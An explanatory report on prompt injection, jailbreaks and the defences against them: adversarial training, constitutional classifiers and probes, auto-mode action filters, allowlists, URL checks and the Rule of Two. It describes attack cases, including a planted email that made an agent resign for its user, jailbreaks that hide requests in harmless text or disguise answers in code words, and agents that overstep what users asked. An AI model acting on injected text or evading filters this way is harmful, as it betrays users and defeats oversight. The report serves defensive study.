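Wallace and colleagues used an attacking model to write training examples in 2024, and OpenAI has since begun doing this continuously for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks and releases the improved version to users.

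In one attack the system discovered, a planted email told the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. An attack like this takes several steps, so a pass or fail at the end would give the attacker little to learn from. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, so the company has some chance of finding a weakness before they do.

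The method can fix only the weaknesses that its attacker finds. An attacker with more computing power may find others, as may a human criminal with a different idea of what an office email looks like. OpenAI itself compares prompt injection to scams, which it doesn't expect anyone to eliminate. Training attacker and defender at the same time adds another difficulty, according to Guo and colleagues. Both sides keep working on the real problem if a script decides who won, but with a judge model they can drift toward producing whatever the judge scores highly. Guo and colleagues suspect that this kind of training may require script-graded rewards at large scale, which would exclude most jailbreaks because a script usually can't grade them.

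### Character

Another approach is to give a model reasons and general values, in the hope that it will work out what to do with a planted instruction. Anthropic describes the values it wants in a constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. The constitution tells Claude to treat instructions in emails, search results and tool output as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding what the user would want. Wallace and colleagues instead trained a model to answer as though it had never seen the planted text, which leaves it unable to warn anyone about the injection.

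OpenAI moved somewhat in the same direction with its updated Model Spec of October 2026. The guidance is now based on faithfulness to human intent, and instructions matter because they are usually the clearest signal of what people value. On that view, an instruction on a stranger's web page carries little weight in itself, because it isn't evidence of what the user wants.

The evidence is mixed on whether values a model learns in one setting govern its behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the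 test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

IH-Challenge seems compatible with the finding about narrow training, even though its exercises were narrow and their effect spread. Guo and colleagues varied their tasks so that no shortcut would work, and most of their tests also consisted of conflicts between ranked instructions. Generalizing a rule about ranks from PINs to emails is a smaller step than generalizing good character from an advice column to an agent with access to a bank account. None of the character studies measured prompt injection, so the case for relying on character there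 rests mostly on plausibility. Relying on character is attractive because no list of examples can include every form a planted instruction might take.

### Scores on one benchmark

The Gray Swan indirect prompt injection benchmark gives the broadest comparison of current models. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers. It replays attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions that worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface, and the attacks are meant to cause harm that can't be undone, such as leaked data, deleted files or payments. The table's success rates for the 28-scenario version come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, and those for the 37-scenario version come from its later report on Fable 5.1.

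| Model | Scenarios | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Filters during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | 2.0% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 28 | 3.1% | 20.0% | Unknown |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 28 | not given | 16.5% | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Misuse filters on, injection filters off |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 0.6% | 6.5% | Misuse filters on, injection filters off |
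| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Misuse filters on, injection filters off |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 37 | not given | 9.2% | Unknown |

Opus 5 appears twice, and its rate for fifteen attempts more than doubled between the two versions. The model was the same, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had started to require outside testers to leave its general misuse filters running. These filters screen for dangerous work in fields such as hacking and biology, and when one is triggered, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable is the version that has strong safeguards of this kind and that Anthropic can offer to everyone.

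The substitute model answered 23% of the requests in Fable 5.1's test. That would make the measurement unreliable if the two models differed much, but the attack success rate was 0.06% for the substitute (one success in 1,653 runs) and 0.07% for Fable 5.1 itself (four in 5,471). The rise in Opus 5's rate therefore probably reflects the new attacks more than the substitution. The evidence is thin, though, because Fable 5.1's overall score is based on only five successful attacks.

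Most of the remaining successes came through graphical interfaces, where an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. This may be because training has concentrated on text. Wallace and colleagues left injections in images and audio to later work, but most injections reach an agent that operates a screen through images.

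Claude's lead over other companies' models is large enough that even considerable measurement error would not erase it. Most of the other models in the later test failed between 24% and 53% of the time within fifteen attempts, and any filters protecting them would have lowered those rates. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, which makes the later comparison fairer but also means that every model in it faced attacks written for other models.

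For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

### When the attacker has studied the test

Models did much worse in Anthropic's coding test against a stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's attacking program. Gray Swan trained this version for longer and on more varied attacks. Without injection filters, and with the models reasoning before they answered, 90.9% of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5, 86.9% against Fable 5, and 19.5% against Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. It succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and Fable 5, and in 36 against Sonnet 5. A detector that inspects tool results lowered the success rate against Opus 5 to 18.2%.

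Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, so Anthropic regards the result as a stress test. Still, Opus 5 had failed 0.4% of single attempts on the benchmark. The gap between the two results suggests that training has helped the model resist current attacks and made new ones harder to find, but has not removed the underlying weakness. Coding agents are also a likely target for attackers willing to prepare this way, because many are the same product with the same tools, and an attacker can buy access and practise.

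Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 56.9%, but every successful attack was on the substitute model, Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests after the hacking filter had been triggered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. This doesn't show that the model is immune, because the filter determined which requests reached it and may have diverted the attacks most likely to succeed. The filter was meant to prevent misuse by users, but it sent poisoned content to a model with weaker resistance to injection. The same thing happened with the earlier version of Shade. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when Anthropic first tested it, and in 2.68% in a later test in which Opus 4.8 answered more than half of the requests. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

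### Users who ask for harm

Progress against planted instructions doesn't guarantee progress against a manipulative user. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check. Yet Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which has the lowest injection rate in the table. Opus 5.5 shows a similar split. When tested as an agent without the usual safeguards, it helped with permitted security work more often than the other models compared, but also refused malicious requests least often.

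Even refusal rates for malicious users vary with the task. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of harmful coding requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, such as collecting data on private individuals, Opus 5 refused more often, at 93.8% compared with 85.7% for Mythos 5.1. Ranking sources helps little here, because the request does come from the user, who has a legitimate claim to the model's help, and a security tester's honest request can be identical to a criminal's. The right response depends on who is asking and why, and the model usually has only the user's word for that.

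## How do classifiers around a model work, and what do they stop?

A classifier placed around a model lets a developer apply a strict rule to a few very dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, without making the model more reluctant about everything else. The classifier can't tell who a user is any better than the model can. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best documented example of this approach.

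### The first generation

Anthropic introduced these classifiers in January 2025. Their constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what users may get from the model. It is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from the rules and trained two classifiers on them. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer without the prompt.

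According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a pair of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The pair also raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In a contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

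### Reading the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the first generation of these classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and have the model put them together, so that the input classifier missed the request. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier had no access to the prompt that set up the code words, so the answer passed for cooking advice.

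Such attacks also make the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Someone using these attacks to get help building a weapon would therefore get worse advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then rescores the whole conversation after each batch of tokens in the answer, so it can stop an answer partway through. It has the prompt as context, so a code defined there no longer hides much. Scattered pieces are also easier to recognise once the model starts to reassemble them. The old input classifier could do this job without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it on answers too increased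 the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all conversations are harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on every one. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better second stage, which makes the decision. The average cost is

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

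In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore have saved little more.

The final version has an activation probe as its first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average is about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units. That is 18 times less compute than running the second stage on everything, and about 8 times less than the first cascade, which matches the reduction the researchers report. The first cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, largely because Anthropic had switched to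 a newer, more efficient model. Multiplied together, the 5.4-fold and 8-fold reductions give the roughly 40-fold reduction in the paper's headline result.

A cascade also allows the first stage to raise many false alarms. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000, and the system refuses about 500. If every escalation led to a refusal, one exchange in 18 would be refused. But the system can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, because the second stage never examines it. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second recognises 97% of those, the system catches 95%. Developers therefore set the first stage to escalate any exchange that looks even slightly suspicious.

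### How the probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · (activations at token t) + b

The function σ turns this score into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

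Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent question about swimming pool chemicals, and only one of them later turns to the subject of poison gas. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, because half the conversations with that opening are labelled harmful.

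The researchers made two changes. First, they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't set off the alarm. Second, they gave each token's error a weight that depends on its averaged score:

loss = sum over all tokens of (weight × error)

weight of a token = exp(its score / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(score / τ) over all tokens)

The number τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the researchers set it to 1. If the innocent opening scores −4 and a later passage scores +2, a token in the later passage counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns dangerous. But a confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty. This suits the probe's use, since a single alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

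The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose work was not in the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It also flagged more harmless science questions than that classifier did. Both changes to the training helped, and so did reading every layer of the model instead of a few.

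The best results came from combining the two. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange that scores above zero. A probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. Scores of +4 and −1 give +1.75, and the system blocks the exchange. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The test on 7,000 exchanges only weakly supports that claim, because the set was fixed and nobody had written the attacks to fool a probe.

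Other work also supports using probes to reduce the compute that classifiers need. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade at Google DeepMind that calls a language model on less than 10% of cases and still misses fewer attacks than the language model alone. The company has used what it learned to deploy probes against misuse for cyberattacks.

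### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak. Each had to develop one strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of details from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions was a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

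| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

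The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none would still turn up by chance about 12% of the time. Stronger evidence is that four strategies got the model to answer all eight questions under the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours' work, while none did so under the newest in about 1,736 hours of attempts.

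Even that result has limits, because nobody in the paid programme fully broke the first cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that ordinary software bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

The newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which it scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's original rate of 0.38%. But the version of the first-generation system that Anthropic rebuilt for this study refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7%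 for the first generation, so its main achievement was to reduce the compute that the protection requires.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible when the forbidden subject is narrow. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, needed much broader protection because it could do expert work in hacking and biology. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

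Many of those sessions were harmless, and Anthropic knew they would be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of request:

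- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security;
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign uses, such as debugging.

The classifiers are supposed to block the first two kinds. They also block a large share of the third kind and occasionally some of the fourth, to reduce the number of dangerous requests that get through.

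The margin also limits the harm from small failures. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and if the classifier's boundary is far from anything dangerous, a small breach reaches only harmless material. Anthropic says this was true of the best-known bypass of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older models could do all of this too. The US government nonetheless imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

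Most of the evidence that the stricter classifiers work comes from Anthropic and its partners. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledged, however, that the British government's AI security institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

Classifiers can block harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports results from the independent testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of science exam questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, the system scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every block as a failure, the system scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions, though none were attempts to build weapons.

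The difference between the two scores comes entirely from questions that Opus 4.8, the older model used as a fallback, answered correctly. Which score matches a customer's experience depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically, but developers who use the newer model through its API get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on.

The loss in performance is also concentrated in a few fields. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, found that the fallback occurred on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and still ranked the system first.

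On long tasks, falling back to another model can lower the success rate. Agents' Last Exam tests agents on extended work, and Fable 5's classifiers intervened in about 35% of its tasks, sometimes partway through. The success rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that gap may be because the tasks Opus 4.8 took over were harder, but some loss is to be expected, since Opus 4.8 working alone had a success rate of only 15.8% on the test.

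Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, but Anthropic has since reduced how many it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%, and a newer model, Opus 5, now answers the rest. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefit most, while professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

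Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Fewer interventions therefore don't necessarily mean that a classifier has become more accurate.

### Can a filter recognise a planted instruction?

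All of these classifiers look for forbidden subjects. A prompt injection may not mention one, because the action it is meant to trigger, such as forwarding an email or deleting a file, can be harmless in other circumstances. OpenAI pointed out that detecting a well-made injection is like detecting a lie. To recognise the restructuring email from the first section as an attack, a filter would need information showing that no such meeting took place last Thursday, that the company's compliance system is not at the address given, and that nobody had authorised the assistant to use it. A filter usually has none of this information, so OpenAI recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do.

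The argument applies to well-made attacks, but many attacks are crude. Even against the stronger version of Shade, the detector on tool results stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. However, an attacker who still succeeds nearly one time in five won't need many attempts.

A filter on actions avoids this problem, as in the inbox example, because it compares the action with the user's request. If instructions in a file lead a coding agent to try to send a project's passwords to an outside address, the filter checks whether the user's request called for that, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the instructions were.

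### Auto mode

Anthropic has built this kind of filter into Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users approved 93% of these requests, and many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the requests with two checks, one on what the agent reads and one on what it does.

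The first check scans the results of tools, such as web pages and files, before they reach the agent. If something looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to stick to the user's request. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still receives the content. But the warning, like a system prompt, works only if training has made the model likely to follow it.

The second check examines proposed actions. Simple rules first allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results, because they may contain planted text that misled the agent. It also doesn't see anything the agent has written in its own words, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action by, for instance,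 claiming that the user had already agreed.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Including the agent's words and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages, like the constitutional cascade. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token and errs on the side of blocking. The second runs only on what the first blocked and reasons about the case before deciding.

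| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first caught. The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

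At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a job with 50 harmless calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Auto mode makes these errors tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. It stops and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An agent can also start other agents, and each new agent receives its instructions as though they came from a user. A filter watching only the new agent would therefore treat anything in those instructions as authorised. Auto mode checks the instructions before the new agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the real user wrote. It also checks the new agent's record at the end, in case something the agent read while working hijacked it.

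### How well auto mode works

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports this decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

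Results against deliberate attackers are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a set Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement was more than memorisation.

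In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the models had resisted almost all of the attacks without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter works. The attacks were also written for an older Claude model. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published later that month. It succeeded in 60–80% of a handful of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode. Each step looked reasonable on its own, which makes such an attack hard to catch for any filter that approves actions one at a time.

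### What the user never said

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

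Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied the same weakness in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave the agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files from experiments, with no attacker involved. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The permission checkers approved 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones.

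The checkers' job was very hard because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it should keep colleagues' files. Knowing who owns each file doesn't help a checker if nobody has said that ownership matters.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

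The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. On the same 132 actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and wrong blocks fell to 2–3%. Showing checkers the tool results and file details had made no overall difference before, but it reduced misses further once the limits were explicit.

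These are best-case results, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. They do suggest that an action filter often lacks a clear statement of what the user allows, much as the input filters OpenAI described lack the facts that would expose a lie. The action filter's gap is easier to close, because the user can state the limits and an attacker outside the conversation can't change them. Stating the limits also helps the agent itself. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But a user has to think of the limits first, and someone who asks an agent to tidy up old files may not know that a colleague's work is among them.

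## What can allowlists and permission limits guarantee?

A task's limits are easier to rely on when ordinary software enforces them. Hard limits, such as allowlists and restricted permissions, don't require anyone to recognise an attack. Their designers assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and they decide in advance what a fooled model can still do.

In source–sink analysis, an attack needs a source, a way to influence the agent, and a sink, an action that does damage in the wrong circumstances. In the inbox example, the stranger's email is the source and the sending tool is the sink. Removing either one stops the attack. An email assistant has to read email, so designers mostly work on the sink. OpenAI uses this analysis for ChatGPT and aims to prevent dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information from happening silently.

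### Lists and sandboxes

An allowlist names the tools, recipients or websites that an agent may use, and software blocks everything else. The software company Red Hat recommends that each tool accept only narrowly defined inputs and check authorisation itself, so that "the model is never the authority". A message-sending tool built this way might refuse any address that isn't in the company directory. Logging the agent in under the employee's name is not enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it may take there.

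A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It limits the damage as long as the agent can't change the sandbox. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who described attacks in which the agent's own output redefined the sandbox's boundaries, and others in which an allowlist made the attacker's work easier because it already permitted the commands the agent needed. An allowlist permits a command regardless of its purpose, so an attacker can misuse a flexible command that was allowed because developers use it every day.

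### Web addresses that carry data

Permitted services can also carry data out. When a program requests a web address, the site receives the whole address, including any private detail a fooled model has added. This can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image. The security company PromptArmor describes a variant in chat apps that fetch a preview of every link in a message. If an agent replies through such an app, data can leave as soon as the message appears, without the user clicking anything.

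OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of reputable sites doesn't solve the problem of an agent leaking data through the web addresses it loads. Many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's Safe Url check therefore examines the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A crawler records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. The software lets the agent load an address the crawler has already seen, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another way or shows the user a warning.

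The check also interrupts legitimate requests. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's city. The link is useful, but it reveals where the user lives. ChatGPT also asks the user to confirm every link to sites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to index them.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. A page that passes may still contain lies or planted instructions. The agent's choice among permitted addresses can also reveal a little information at a time, as OpenAI acknowledges. Johann Rehberger notes this limit in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger, who reported data leaks through web addresses to OpenAI in 2023, still calls the new check a significant improvement. A check protects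 only the products that use it, and OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

### Asking the user

Many of these designs fall back on asking the user. In 2023 Simon Willison predicted that this would fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and later evidence largely supports him. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an agent's actions allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode approved most of the dangerous commands.

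Some people turn off permission prompts because they appear so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

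Better prompts would help with some of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and keeping the strongest warnings for those that can't. It also cautions vendors against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit or fatigue. But even a clear description of an action may not be enough, because the information needed to judge it may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Sending a spreadsheet to a contractor is harmless unless the agent copied the payroll into it three steps earlier. Some products therefore ask the user to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the coding agent Devin does this.

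Users could instead write their own rules before the agent starts. Among the first 94 participants in the permissions experiment, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions individually did. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but user-written rules still did worse when the researchers recruited more people. Designs that rely on ordinary users to write the policy may therefore block less overreach.

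### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns source–sink analysis into a rule for a whole session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent have at most two of these three properties at once:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

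An agent should not work without human approval or some other reliable check if it needs to access private data, process untrusted content, and also either communicate externally or make changes such as deleting a file. Meta adapted this rule from Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which the third condition was only external communication.

The assistant in the inbox example has all three properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real email. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant send email only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C is the only option that suits an employee who gets real email from strangers. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access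 to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents every harm. An agent with only A and B can still give its user false information, and a person who approves a draft without reading it provides no protection. Fogel calls the rule a helpful heuristic, but says researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. The rule is also coarse, because one email from a stranger makes the whole session untrusted, even if the agent's next action has nothing to do with that email.

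### Two models instead of one

A finer approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

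To summarise an email, the privileged model issues a command for the controller to fetch the message and store it under a name such as VAR1. A second command makes the controller get a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model and store it as VAR2, and a third makes it display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, so instructions in the email can't reach it. It may see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can verify that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".

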